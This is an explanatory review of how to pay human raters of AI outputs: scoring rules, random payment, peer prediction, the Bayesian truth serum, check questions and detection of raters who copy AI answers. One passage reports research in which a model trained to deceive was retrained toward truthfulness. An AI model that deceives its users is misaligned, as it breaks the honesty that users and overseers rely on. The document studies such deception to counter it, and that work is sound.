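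This makes the low error rates weaker evidence for the binarized rule than they seem. If people tell the truth even when lying would earn them more, their truthfulness under a good rule can't be credited to the rule. The two research teams disagree about whether showing people the incentives does harm, but neither found that it helps much on easy questions. It would still be unwise for a developer to rely on the linear rule, which pays raters in proportion to their stated confidence if they're right. Somebody who rates for a living has much more time to discover that overstating confidence pays more than a student answering 11 questions does.

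### Simple questions against complex rules

The laboratory studies used students, who were given careful instructions. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, recruited 470 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs that is much more like the places where many raters work. One group earned a flat 20 cents for each part of the task. The others could win 40 cents, under either the binarized rule or BDM (named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak), a version of the price list method that doesn't show a list. Both groups that could win the bonus read a description of the procedure in words and were told that accurate reports would maximize their chance of winning.

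For dice rolls and similar events with known probabilities, the payment rule made no significant difference on average. Answers were exactly right 59.5% of the time with the flat fee, 61.6% with the binarized rule and 53.6% with BDM. But people took about 66 seconds to read the payment instructions and pass a quiz on them with the flat fee, and about 160 seconds with either of the more complex rules. They found BDM the hardest to understand, rating it 3.6 on a five-point difficulty scale, compared with 3.0 for the binarized rule.

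Accuracy varied widely between participants. Those who were weak with numbers were 43 percentage points less likely to give the right probability, and those who failed a basic attention check were 14 points less likely. Neither payment rule measurably helped either group, but the rules did seem to help people without a college degree. Among attentive participants who were good with numbers, those without a degree had an estimated accuracy of about 78% with the flat fee and 88% under the binarized rule, which matched graduates' accuracy with the flat fee. Education may be a proxy for something else, such as income, since the bonus would matter more to people who earn less.

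Payment had a clearer effect on questions without a known probability. Participants stated how sure they were of four facts about politics and history, and how likely other people were to get them right. The binarized rule cut the share of answers at exactly 50% by about 9 percentage points for the facts and 14 for other people's knowledge. Answers that moved away from 50% tended to move in the right direction.

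This looks like the opposite of the urn result, where the same rule pulled people towards 50%. The two results are compatible if people report 50% for different reasons. Someone who knows the chance is 80% and reports 50% is hedging, but someone who answers 50% to a question about the coal industry may not have thought about it, and a bonus gives them a reason to. Burdea and Woon also left figures out of their instructions because of the urn experiment. The extra thought a bonus prompts could be useful for raters, who often have to work out what they believe. But a few cents didn't make people impartial. Democrats and Republicans each expected their own side to know more, whichever way they were paid, although the two sides did about equally well.

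More recent work is less favorable to the binarized rule. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) found that it led to systematically larger errors than simply asking, and took more time and effort. BDM also reduced accuracy, but by less. According to 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, being good with numbers reduced people's errors under BDM but not under the binarized rule, which did badly at every level of skill. The events again had known probabilities, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit for beliefs that take thought.

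Some older evidence favors payment. *Belief elicitation* compared five paid methods with unpaid questions in a two-player game, and found that the beliefs people stated when paid were better at predicting their own later actions. It found no differences among the five methods. If a developer does pay raters, the choice of formula may therefore matter less than how the developer presents it to them.

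### Whether to show raters the formula

Taken at face value, the urn experiment suggests telling raters that honest answers give them the best chance of the bonus, and offering the formula only to those who ask. Almost nobody will ask, since only one of the 60 participants who were told they could have the details at the end requested them.

Danz and colleagues are uneasy about the advice not to explain the payment rule, although it comes from their own data. An incentive is supposed to work because people respond to it, so a payment rule that works best when nobody understands it is hardly an incentive. If raters answer honestly because they trust the statement that honesty pays best, the formula only keeps that statement true.

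Fairness also matters more for raters than for students. A student loses at most a few dollars in an afternoon, but raters may depend on their bonuses and have a good claim to know how their pay is worked out. An offer that one person in 60 takes up does little to meet that claim. Secrecy also may not last, because raters compare notes, and the participants who saw only their results became as unreliable after just four rounds as those who had known everything from the start.

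The description-only version is a better compromise. Participants read that the computer would draw two random numbers. They won if the event happened and their report was higher than the smaller number, or if it didn't happen and their report was lower than the larger one. This is the complete rule, so anyone who wanted the formula could derive it. With this description, 24.5% of reports were false, statistically indistinguishable from the 21.7% without details, and there was no significant pull towards the middle. More participants said they understood how their answers affected their pay, 83% compared with 70%.

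Healy and Kagel got the opposite results but give nearly the same advice. They recommend using a price list, putting the details in the instructions rather than on the answer screens, and telling people plainly that answering truthfully maximizes their expected earnings. A developer can follow both teams' advice by explaining the whole rule once, keeping that explanation available to raters throughout, and showing no payoff figures alongside the questions. The statement about truthful answers must be true of the rule in use, so the developer cannot use the linear rule.

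### From urns to answers about painkillers

None of these experiments involved raters of AI outputs, and the 41.5% false-report rate shouldn't be read as a forecast for them. It comes from one screen design and a question whose answer was plainly visible. Extra effort could hardly improve those answers, so the incentives could do more harm than good. A rater judging whether a medical answer contains an error, however, can improve by reading it again.

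The arithmetic does carry over. A rater who reports 50% when a careful reading would have led to 80% gives up 9 percentage points of the chance of winning. With a 40-cent prize, reading two medical answers carefully therefore raises the rater's expected pay by 3.6 cents. Reporting 70% instead of 80% costs the rater less than half a cent on any question. Only a larger prize would make these amounts matter, and it would also give raters more reason to study the rule.

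In a real project the developer can't tell which reports are false, because there is no printed probability to compare them with. Check questions, which have known answers, help only partly. If raters who report 70% turn out to be right 80% of the time, they may be hedging, or they may sincerely underrate themselves. Either way, the developer can use 80% in the training weights. But this correction works only if most raters who report 70% believe roughly the same thing. If half believe 90% and are hedging while the other half believe 70%, the average hides the difference in confidence that the weights were meant to capture.

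It may be better to ask for less precision, as Danz and colleagues suggest. Suppose the developer wants a pharmacist to see every answer about which the rater is less than 90% sure. The developer then needs only one row of the price list, which can be put to the rater as "Would you rather have the bonus if the pharmacist agrees with you, or a 90% chance of the same bonus?" A rater who is 60% sure and bets on agreement lowers their chance of winning by 30 percentage points, whereas reporting 90% under the binarized rule would have lowered it by only 9. The question is also easy to explain, and the developer needs only the rater's choice to decide whether to send the answer to the pharmacist.

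Entry 1, the choice of the better answer for this patient, is harder to pay for because it is a preference, so there is no event to score it against. The developer could base payment on what other raters say, but that has its own problems. Alternatively, it could pay a flat fee, ask raters to express their confidence in words such as "slightly" and "much", and use the answers cautiously. Present evidence favors starting with the flat fee.

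## Paying for several answers when there is no answer key

Paying raters more than a flat fee is difficult for a developer because paying for every answer on a form can distort each one, and because a preference such as entry 1 has no answer key.

### When one answer insures another

Suppose a pharmacist will later choose between answers A and B. The developer asks each rater two questions: "Which answer will the pharmacist choose?" and "Do you expect to be right?" Each correct reply earns 40 cents. One rater thinks there is a 70% chance the pharmacist will choose A.

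| The rater's replies | Pay if the pharmacist chooses A | Pay if the pharmacist chooses B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, and "yes" | 80 cents | 0 | 56 cents |
| A, and "no" | 40 cents | 40 cents | 40 cents |

A rater earns more on average by replying honestly, but earns 40 cents whatever happens by giving contradictory replies. A rater who depends on the money may prefer the certain 40 cents, and the developer would then record that the rater chose A and expected to be wrong. Few people would contradict themselves so openly, but if the second question asked for a percentage, they could do it less obviously by understating their confidence.

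Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues looked for this behavior in a two-player game in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments* (2008). A player could take a safe 10 points or trust a partner, which earned 14 points if the partner cooperated and 7 if not. Players also earned up to 15 points for guessing how many of the nine other people in the room would cooperate. Anyone who trusted a partner could therefore insure themselves by guessing that few would cooperate. The researchers found no sign that people did so. But in the published version, *Belief elicitation in experiments* (2010), they reported that many people did insure themselves when the opportunity was obvious and the incentive strong, and that some changed their own answers because they expected others to do it.

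Besides caution, people may misreport across questions because some rewards are worth more together. Economists at Ohio State University imagine asking someone to choose between an apple and a left shoe, then between a banana and a right shoe. If the person gets both choices, they do best to choose the two shoes, even if they would rather have fruit than a single shoe.

### Drawing one answer for payment

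The standard remedy is to pay for only one answer, which a computer draws at random after the rater has finished. In the pharmacist example, a rater who honestly replies "A" and "yes" now has a 70% chance of earning 40 cents, whichever question the computer draws. A rater who replies "A" and "no" has a 70% chance if the computer draws the first question and a 30% chance if it draws the second, or 50% overall. The contradictory reply no longer guarantees any money, because only one of the two answers can earn a payment.

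The argument works for any number of questions. A lie on one question gets the rater something worse if the computer draws that question, and changes nothing otherwise. This assumes that people prefer an arrangement that is at least as good for them whichever question comes up, and better for at least one. Azrieli and colleagues call this assumption statewise monotonicity. They prove that if the developer assumes nothing else about raters, a random draw is essentially the only incentive-compatible way to pay for several decisions.

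A rater could have a reason to violate the assumption, even though it sounds hard to reject. The 70% in the example is only the rater's guess about the pharmacist, while replying "A" and "no" gives a 50% chance whatever the pharmacist thinks. A rater who dislikes unknown odds might take the 50%. That rater is treating the two questions as one gamble, which the random draw was meant to prevent.

Experiments on random payment have had mixed results. In *Validated RIS* (2025), Calford and Chakraborty gave 1,003 people online a series of decisions, mostly between lotteries, and told them that the computer might draw any one decision for payment. About half then answered one question again, knowing that it alone would decide their pay. Answers to two of the four questions tested this way differed under the random draw. The draw also changed the relationship between answers in five of six pairs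 of questions. For example, 59% of people made consistent choices on two related lottery questions under the draw, compared with an estimated 69% without the distortion. A developer who checks whether a rater's correctness scores fit their choice could therefore find inconsistencies caused by the payment method.

Layout may explain some of the failures. Brown and Healy (*Separated Decisions*, 2018) found that random payment worked as intended for a list of choices when they shuffled the rows and showed each on its own screen. People were then more likely to contradict themselves across rows, which the researchers attribute to real inconsistency in their preferences. A developer using a price list to measure confidence should therefore be wary of showing all 100 rows together. The single-row version, a choice between a bet on the pharmacist's agreement and a 90% chance of the same bonus, avoids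 the problem.

Paying for one randomly drawn entry also weakens the incentive to read each one carefully. In the earlier example, careful reading raised a rater's expected pay by 3.6 cents under the binarized rule with a 40-cent prize. If the computer draws one of nine entries to pay, the gain falls to 0.4 cents. The developer can restore it by raising the prize to $3.60, which costs no more on average than offering a 40-cent prize for each of the nine entries.

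### Paying raters to agree

Random payment still requires a way to score the answer that the computer draws. When there is no pharmacist or fact to check the answer against, the developer can compare it with other raters' answers. This is called peer prediction, and the simplest version pays a rater when the answers match.

Suppose answer A leaves out a warning about stomach ulcers, and raters must say whether it omits anything important. One rater notices the missing warning but expects only 25% of the others to notice it. If raters earn 40 cents for matching the answer of another rater chosen at random, this rater can expect to earn 10 cents by reporting the omission and 30 cents by answering "no omission". A rater who answers "no omission" without reading earns just as much as one who reads carefully and gives the same answer.

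According to *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), simple agreement works only if each rater, whatever they have seen, believes that others are more likely to give the same answer as them than any other answer. People with unusual knowledge or tastes often have good reason to believe the opposite, and the developer would miss their honest answers most.

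### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a way to pay raters when there is no answer key. Each rater gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule rewards answers that are more common than the raters predicted, even if only a minority gives them.

Suppose 100 raters answer the question about omissions. Those who noticed the missing warning predict that 25% of raters will report it, and those who didn't notice predict 12%. In fact, 30 raters report it. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its typical predicted share:

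| Answer | Actual share | Typical prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Something is missing" | 30% | 15% | ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69 |
| "Nothing is missing" | 70% | 84% | ln(0.70/0.84) = −0.18 |

(The typical prediction is a geometric average, so the two figures don't add up to exactly 100%.)

The minority answer wins because twice as many people gave it as the raters had predicted. Raters don't know the result when they answer, so honesty has to look more profitable in advance. A rater who noticed the omission expects 25% of people to report it, but expects most of the others to have missed it and to predict only 12%, which puts the typical prediction at about 14%. Reporting the omission therefore looks profitable. A rater who didn't notice it expects 12% to report it, but knows that those few will predict 25% and pull the typical prediction up to about 13%. To this rater, "something is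 missing" looks slightly overpredicted, so "nothing is missing" looks like the better answer.

The rule also scores the predictions, deducting nothing for a perfect prediction and more for worse ones. In this example, predicting 25% lowers the score by about 0.01, and predicting 12% lowers it by 0.11.

All of this relies on raters treating their own reading as evidence of what others saw. It also requires many raters who start with the same beliefs, so that they differ only in what they noticed. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, call this second assumption unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice. They apply a related rule to AI models instead of human raters, scoring each model's answer by how much it helps another model predict a third model's answer. They prove that honesty can be approximately the best policy in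 a large and varied group, even when starting beliefs differ. In their experiments, training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that a model had lost when the researchers trained it to deceive.

The truth serum makes the task more complex for human raters. They must again fill in entry 9, the prediction of other people's answers, which the designer had removed from the painkiller form. Their pay also depends on logarithms and on predictions they never see, so they would have to trust the developer that honest answers earn more.

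### A bonus for one match and a penalty for another

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a rule for choices between two outputs that doesn't need predictions. It uses a third output and two other raters. Suppose Alice compares answers A and B to the painkiller question. Bob compares a third answer, C, with B, and Chad compares C with A. Alice's pay depends on their choices as follows:

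| Bob's choice, C or B | Chad's choice, C or A | Alice's pay if she chose A | Alice's pay if she chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | +1 | −1 |
| B | C | −1 | +1 |
| C | C | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 0 |

Alice gains a point for choosing A if Bob's and Chad's choices together rank A above C and C above B. She loses a point if they rank the answers in the opposite order. The slides for *Carrot and Stick* describe the first case as agreeing with Bob while disagreeing with Chad, because Alice and Bob both reject B while Chad rejects C. The paper's formula awards 2 points instead of 1, which only changes the scale.

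If A is better than B, then C should beat A less often than it beats B. Suppose A and B have the earlier Bradley-Terry rewards of 2.1 and 1.0, and C has a reward of 1.5. C then beats B 62% of the time and A 35% of the time, so Alice earns 0.27 points on average by choosing A and loses the same amount by choosing B. If C is the best of the three, with a reward of 3.0, it beats B 88% of the time and A 71% of the time, and Alice still earns 0.17 points on average by choosing A.

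This works in general under an assumption called strong stochastic transitivity. If a majority of raters would choose A over C, and a majority would choose C over B, then an even larger majority must choose A over B. Chen, Feng and Yu also assume that the outputs look alike until someone reads them, and that raters differ only by chance in what they see. Under these conditions, honesty is an equilibrium, so if Bob and Chad are honest, Alice lowers her average pay by lying.

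Other equilibria exist. If Bob and Chad choose at random, or both always choose the output listed first, Alice's average pay is zero whatever she answers, so she has no reason to read. Raters do earn more when all of them are honest. This is better than paying for simple agreement, where a crowd that always gives the same answer earns the full bonus. But if everyone chose the output they thought was worse, they would earn as much as honest raters. Chen, Feng and Yu also leave out the effort of reading, and raters may not think a few points are worth ten minutes of it.

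A shared bias is a bigger threat to the painkiller project. Suppose Alice notices a dangerous mistake in A but knows that most raters fall for its confident tone. She expects Bob and Chad to favor A, so she earns more by choosing it too. The assumption that raters can't tell in advance which output others will prefer rules this case out, but real raters often can. The researchers raise a similar objection about polarized tastes: someone who expects both peers to have opposite preferences may have a reason to lie.

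The researchers tested the rule on an existing dataset of sushi preferences, using full rankings of ten kinds of sushi from 249 people. With the real rankings, over 75% of people would have earned money on average, compared with about half when the researchers replaced everyone's answers with random ones. They chose people with similar backgrounds who had spent more than five minutes on the ranking, so the data suited the assumption. Even then, up to a quarter would have earned nothing or lost money on average for answers that the test treated as honest. Since nobody in the dataset was answering for this bonus, the test can't show whether the rule would have changed what people said.

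### Agreement on a whole ranking

Rewarding simple agreement works better for rankings than for single answers, under some conditions. Chen and colleagues give a rater one point for each pair of items that the rater and a peer put in the same order, and subtract one for each pair they put in opposite orders. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs, so agreeing on five and disagreeing on one earns 4 points.

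Their proof requires that, whatever a rater has seen, a peer is more likely to rank any two outputs in the rater's honest order than in the reverse order. As with the bonus-penalty rule, the outputs must also look alike beforehand. Under these conditions, honesty raises average pay and gives the rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as lying would. The rule therefore suits cautious raters and those who care mostly about reaching the minimum score for being rehired. The truth serum and the bonus-penalty rule guarantee only that honesty raises average pay.

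If all raters submit the same fixed ranking, such as the order on the screen, they agree on every pair without reading anything. Chen and colleagues recommend shuffling the outputs separately for each rater and rewording them, so that raters have no common display order to copy. Raters can still rank the outputs by length, however, and this shortcut is tempting for anyone who expects others to take it. Rewording the outputs to equal length would remove the shortcut, but raters would then be judging text the model didn't write.

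### What happened when people faced these rules

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 ways of motivating online workers on a rating task. Some were social, such as a personal appeal with a photo or a reminder to do the right thing, and others were financial, including rewards for accuracy, rewards for agreement, penalties for disagreement and the truth serum. The social methods made no measurable difference. The researchers named the truth serum and penalties for disagreement as the two clear front-runners, according to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). With 14 conditions, though, some of their lead may be luck. One of the researchers' analyses has 1,233 observations, or fewer than 90 per condition if spread evenly.

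A rule called the peer truth serum also did well on Amazon Mechanical Turk. It pays raters more for matching another rater on an uncommon answer, so they have less reason to default to the usual one. Faltings and colleagues, in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (2014), report that it corrected shared biases and raised accuracy by up to 80%, though typical gains were presumably smaller.

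*Trick or Treat* (Gao and colleagues, 2014), the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, reports the most discouraging result. Players in a repeated game reported private information, and a peer prediction rule set their pay. Many learned to coordinate on reports that revealed nothing, although honesty was also an equilibrium. Without peer prediction, most players consistently told the truth, so a peer prediction bonus can make honest people less honest. Repeated play makes coordination easier than it would be for raters who never learn whose answers set their pay, but raters on a long project do talk to each other.

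It is unclear how much of the gain in Shaw, Horton and Chen's experiment came from the payment rule. Hardly any workers could have calculated how the truth serum would score their answers. Both of the leading methods also made workers think about how other people would answer, which may have led them to reread the question. But rewards for agreement also give workers a reason to think about others, and they did less well. Perhaps the threat of losing money made the difference, or perhaps the ranking of the conditions was partly noise.

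An experiment with four groups could separate these explanations. Half the raters would predict other people's answers and half wouldn't, and within each half, some would earn a flat fee and others a bonus based on their peers' answers. If predictions improve ratings even with a flat fee, the developer can ask for them and skip the formula. Raters should enter their prediction only after locking in entry 1, so that they are less likely to shift their own answer towards the majority.

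### Building effort into the theory

Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), try to deal with effort and honesty together. They use a principal-agent model, the standard way economists describe someone paying for work they can't fully observe. The developer is the principal and the raters are the agents, who decide how hard to work on a comparison and whether to report their findings honestly. The model makes the same assumptions about preferences as reward models do, so its results should apply to the data developers collect for RLHF.

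The researchers define three properties that a good payment rule should have, and the names correspond to weaknesses of the rules above:

- Uninformed equilibrium incompatibility is aimed at cases like the one where Bob and Chad choose at random and Alice has no reason to read. Raters who all answer without reading should not be in equilibrium.
- ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility is a version of the usual condition that honesty is a rater's best reply to honest peers.
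- Effort competitiveness concerns whether careful work can compete with cheaper ways of answering.

The bonus-penalty rule satisfies the ordinary form of the honesty condition. It does not rule out uninformed equilibria, though it pays nothing on average in them, and it does not account for effort. Manyika and colleagues propose Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they hope to prove can satisfy all three properties. Until they do, it is a research plan that developers cannot rely on.

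### Raters who paste in AI answers

Raters can now easily agree with each other without reading the material by asking the same AI model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study which found that up to 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI on a text summarization task. AI use is harder to detect in multiple-choice ratings because there is no writing style to examine. If raters are paid simply for agreeing, those who copy from the AI may even earn the most, since their answers match each other closely.

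Zhang and colleagues have the developer ask an AI model to rate the same pairs as the raters, then group the pairs by the AI's answer. Among the pairs for which the AI chose A, the method measures how often two raters agree on the same pair and subtracts how often their answers match on different pairs. Suppose two careful raters each choose A on 70% of these pairs. Their answers on different pairs will match 58% of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.3²), so if they agree on the same pair 70% of the time, they score 0.12. Two raters who copied the AI will both choose A every time, so their answers match 100% of the time on both the same pair and different pairs, and they score zero. Raters who reverse every AI answer also score zero, because their answers are just as uniform within each group.

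Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 10,461 comparisons of AI responses. They treated the original human ratings as honest and replaced some raters with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some nearly always gave the most common answer. The researchers then measured how often a method scores a real rater above a cheat, where guessing gives 0.5. Their method averaged 0.85, compared with 0.65 for simple agreement and no more than 0.70 for three other methods. It was also much more reliable across different mixes of cheats. In the worst tenth of simulated crowds, its figure was 0.77 or lower, while the other methods fell to 0.45 or below, which is worse than guessing.

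These results depend on the developer using the same model that raters copy from. The strongest guarantee requires that, once the developer knows its own AI's answers, copied AI answers don't help it further predict what other raters will say. Zhang and colleagues found that this is generally false, even when both sets of answers come from the same model. A weaker condition held when the models matched: human answers still had more in common with each other than copied answers had with human answers or with other copied answers. That is enough to catch raters who copy some answers outright, but not those who read the outputs and then blend their own view with the AI's. When the models differed, copied answers often kept much more of their resemblance to human ratings. The five models in the study, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also old now, and a newer model that predicts human preferences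 better would leave less for the method to detect.

The score can also be unfair to an honest rater who happens to agree with the AI, because agreeing with it earns little credit. At 0.85, a cheat outscores a real rater about 15% of the time. A low score is therefore a good reason for the developer to look at a rater's recent work, but not to withhold their pay.

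## Using check questions and bonuses to secure effort

Most careless raters aren't trying to deceive anyone, but they earn the same fee whether they read an item or skim it. A developer can measure how carefully each rater works and pay for care, without comparing raters' answers with one another.

### How often a rater flips a coin

In the model that Liu and colleagues use in *How Humans Help LLMs*, effort is a single number, written here as θ, the probability that a rater judges an item carefully instead of picking at random. If careful raters choose answer A with probability p, this rater chooses it with probability

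θp + (1 − θ)/2

If p is 90% and θ is 0.7, that comes to 63% + 15% = 78%.

Like an agreement rate, the 78% isn't enough to estimate θ by itself, because fully careful raters could be split 78 to 22. Estimating effort requires more information, such as an expert's answer, a second answer from the same rater, or an answer known in advance.

A coin flip is a simplified model of careless raters, who often follow a habit instead. For *SWI* (2025), researchers hired people online to grade a language model's statements of intent as bad, fair or good, and included a dummy item to test their attention. About 60% graded the dummy's coherence as good. Random choice among the three grades would have given that result only a third of the time, so many of these raters were probably marking nearly everything as good.

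### Three ways to estimate effort

In expert review, an expert judges some of the rater's items and the developer counts how often the two agree. If the expert chooses A with probability q, they agree with probability

1/2 + 2θ(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

When the pairs are clear and both p and q are 90%, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 82% of the time, and a rater with θ = 0.7 agrees 72% of the time. When the pairs are close and both probabilities are 60%, those figures fall to 52% and 51.4%. Two people flipping coins would agree 50% of the time, so agreement on close pairs is almost useless for measuring effort.

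The formula also treats each careful answer as a random draw from the population's opinions. But a rater who consistently prefers short responses will keep disagreeing with an expert who prefers thorough ones, even when both read carefully, and the developer will mistake the rater's taste for carelessness.

The developer can avoid this problem by showing the same rater some pairs twice and counting how often the two answers match. Liu and colleagues allow for careful raters who sometimes change their minds. If that happens on 5% of repeats, a fully careful rater's answers match 95% of the time, and those of a rater with θ = 0.7 match about 82% of the time.

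Check questions have answers known in advance. If 99% of careful raters would get a check right, a rater with θ = 0.7 will get it right 84% of the time.

The last column of this table gives a rough estimate, from these rates, of how many items a developer must inspect to tell the two raters apart with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction.

| Method | Fully careful rater | Rater with θ = 0.7 | Items needed |
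|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review, clear pairs | 82% agreement | 72% | 200 |
| Expert review, close pairs | 52% agreement | 51.4% | 75,000 |
| Repeated items | 95% consistency | 82% | 60 |
| Check questions | 99% correct | 84% | 30 |

Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison with four real preference datasets, using reward models' predictions in place of people's true preferences. For three of the datasets, even an ideal reviewer would need to check 100 to 500 items per rater to reach a reasonable error rate. The fourth, where most preferences were clear, required far fewer. If each rater completes 1,000 items a week, checking 100 to 500 of them is impractical. A company that could afford that much expert review could have the experts do the rating instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

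Repeated items are cheap by comparison. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of a project where five raters each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents per item. Repeating 5% of the items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters don't just remember their answers, adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Each rater then repeats 100 items, more than the 60 in the table.

A rater who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent without reading anything, and a careful rater with no settled view may not be consistent at all. Check questions can expose the first rater, but only if the shorter answer is clearly better in some of them.

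None of these methods suits ordinary chatbot users, who write their own prompts and have no reason to answer the same question twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest showing them one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive people choose the stronger model 70% of the time, a user who chooses it 60% of the time has an estimated θ of 0.5, halfway between choosing at random and full attention. The developer has to estimate the 70% rate separately, for instance by having experts judge a few dozen pairs. Even then, a user who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's style will look inattentive.

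### A bonus for passing or pay for each right answer

Suppose a rater's work includes 20 check questions. The developer could pay a $4 bonus to anyone who gets at least 16 right, which economists call a binary contract. Or it could pay 20 cents for each right answer, which is a linear contract.

Liu and colleagues compare the two contracts by the developer's loss, which is how far its result falls short of what it could achieve if it saw each rater's effort directly. The loss arises because a careful rater can still slip on a check by chance, and people who dislike risk want higher average pay to accept that uncertainty. If raters didn't mind risk, a linear contract would eliminate the loss even with only one inspected item.

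With n inspected items, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the best binary contract and 1/n under the best linear one. Inspecting 100 items instead of 25 therefore cuts the loss to about 42% of its previous level under the binary contract and about 25% under the linear one. Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract can improve on the 1/n rate.

The binary contract improves slowly as checks are added because raters adjust their effort to the test. A rater who gets 84% of checks right is, in the coin-flip model, guessing on about a third of items. With 20 checks and a pass mark of 16, this rater fails about one time in five and has good reason to try harder. With 500 checks and a pass mark of 400, the same rater fails less than 1% of the time. Raters can therefore aim closer to the pass mark when the test is more accurate, which saves effort but keeps some risk of failing.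 If they kept their effort fixed at a level where their expected score was above the pass mark, that risk would shrink exponentially with the number of checks.

In the proof, extra effort earns the rater money only when it turns a fail into a pass, which is likely only near the pass mark. The expected reward for trying slightly harder, plotted against effort, is therefore a bell curve around the pass mark that gets taller and narrower as n grows. The rater eases off until the extra pay expected from trying slightly harder just makes up for the extra effort. This leaves a safety margin of order √(log n/n), which is so thin that the chance of failing shrinks only at the rate of 1/√(n log n).

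These rates describe what happens as n grows, and don't show which contract is better with 20 checks. The supporting tests were simulations that relied on assumptions about how raters value money and effort. A pass mark also lets the developer hold raters near a chosen standard, whereas linear pay leaves them freer to choose their own. Still, linear pay seems the better default because it is easy to explain, and a rater who makes one mistake loses 20 cents instead of $4.

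### Finding questions with a near-certain answer

A follow-up paper, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), sets two requirements for a check question. It needs a near-certain answer, or raters with unusual tastes will fail it. It should also look like the ordinary items, or raters will concentrate on the checks and put little effort into the rest.

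To find such questions, they run a reward model on the pairs awaiting judgment and pick those for which its predicted preference is closest to 0% or 100%. In most of the six datasets they tested, when they took the tenth of pairs the model was most certain about, its choice matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time. They recommend having experts filter the resulting list and using between a few dozen and a hundred checks, because raters can learn to recognize a smaller set and warn each other about it.

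The expert filter is essential. If one check in ten has the wrong answer on file, a careful rater who answers 30 checks correctly will be marked wrong on three. The reward model was also trained on earlier raters' choices, so if a confident tone misled them, it may score a confident but dangerous answer about painkillers as almost certainly the better one. If that became the answer on file, a pharmacist who noticed the danger would fail the check.

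Obvious check questions also let some skimmers through. Liu, Cai and colleagues describe a second model of low effort, in which θ scales down the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. This model fits a rater who reads everything too quickly better than one who reads some items and guesses on the rest. With θ = 0.7, the skimmer gets 96% of checks right when careful raters get 99%, while a rater who guesses on 30% of items gets 84%. But on ordinary pairs where careful raters choose A 90% of the time, the skimmer chooses it only 82% of the time. Moderately difficult checks would catch more skimmers. They would also fail more raters who read carefully and disagree with the official answer.

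Raters who hand the work to an AI model will probably pass the check questions too, since an AI model found those questions. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), which collected judgments of posts about well-being, therefore added other safeguards. It told participants not to use AI, blocked known browser agents, and flagged anyone who selected and copied an item's text. To catch ordinary inattention, it put three instructed checks in every 30 posts. These checks tell the rater which answer to select.

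### An experiment with 90 raters

Liu, Cai and colleagues compared their checks with instructed ones on Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants. Ninety people each judged which of two AI responses was safer for nine pairs, two of which were checks. Half the participants saw the checks as ordinary questions, and the other half saw them with an added line telling them which response to select. Everyone earned £1, plus £0.50 if they got both checks right, and the task description said that the bonus depended on a check that looked like the other questions.

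The researchers then looked at accuracy on the remaining seven pairs, all of which had fairly clear answers.

| Type of check | People who passed both checks | People who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

They conclude that ordinary-looking checks are better at identifying good raters, and suggest that these checks may also encourage careful work. The experiment can't support that suggestion. Both groups could earn the same bonus and no group worked without one, so the results don't show whether the bonus changed anyone's effort. People who passed may have been careful from the start.

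The evidence that one type of check sorts people better is also weak. Each person judged seven pairs, so one question is worth 14 percentage points, and the difference between the two gaps is less than a third of a question. With 45 people per group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Ordinary-looking checks also test skill at judging safety, which the other seven questions also require, so they should predict accuracy better even if both groups tried equally hard.

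One instructed check also conflicted with the task, which was to choose the safer response. It told participants to select a response that gave advice on hurting a former partner through social media. This instruction appeared at the end of the user's question, so a careful participant might have taken it as part of the material to judge and failed the check by answering sincerely.

To measure how a bonus affects effort, the developer would have to randomly assign raters to a flat fee or a bonus and compare their accuracy on hidden questions. A third group should receive the bonus amount unconditionally, in case higher pay alone makes people work harder.

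### Bonuses compared with flat pay

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues tested bonuses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, though for proofreading rather than judging AI outputs. They inserted 20 typos into an article and paid 1,000 people 50 cents each to find them. Some could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. People offered this bonus found 1.3 more typos on average than people with no bonus (p = 0.042). But people who received the extra $1 unconditionally also found 1.3 more (p = 0.036).

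This is probably because workers on Mechanical Turk fear rejection, which costs them their pay and damages their record. When the researchers guaranteed payment to anyone who found a single typo, people with the unconditional $1 found 1.3 fewer typos (p = 0.024), which eliminated the gain. The guarantee had no significant effect on people who had to earn their bonus. A developer who promises to pay for all completed work can therefore expect more from a conditional bonus than from a general raise. The conditional bonus is also cheaper, because not everyone earns it.

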